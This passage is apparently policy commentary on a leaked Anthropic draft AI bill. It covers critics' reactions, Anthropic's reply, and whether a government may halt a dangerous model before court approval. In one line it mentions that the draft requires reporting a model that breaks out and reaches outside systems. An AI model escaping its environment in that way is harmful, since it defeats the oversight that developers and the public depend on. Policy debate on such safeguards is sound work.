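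Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh only the harm to the developer, and not the harm to the public from leaving the model in use (Infobae, *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA*, 2026). Bullock called the draft pretty reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. He thought it better on evaluators' access to information, and saw a case for limiting powers that a president could use against a company they disliked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock's assessment and disagrees with much of it.

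Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October that the company would revise the wording on overriding state laws and reconsider the threshold. He defended court approval but conceded that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He noted that the draft lets a court halt internal use and requires developers to report a model that breaks out and reaches outside systems. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz answers that a government should take down a dangerous model before arguing the case, particularly if its only information from inside the laboratory comes from an evaluator the developer chose.

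Under the DMA, a gatekeeper has to obey a decision while challenging it in court, which is the order Mowshowitz wants. Anthropic's draft would shift the burden of waiting for a ruling from the company to the public. That might be tolerable in a dispute over an app store fee, but not in one over a model that could help someone release a pathogen.

Anthropic's experience in June is the best argument for its position, because a government can misuse a power to act first, and a home government has more ways and motives to single out a company. Prior court approval is one safeguard against that. An order that expires after 45 days, with a quick hearing at which the government must prove its case, would protect the developer almost as well without leaving a dangerous model running while a court decides whether to approve the order.
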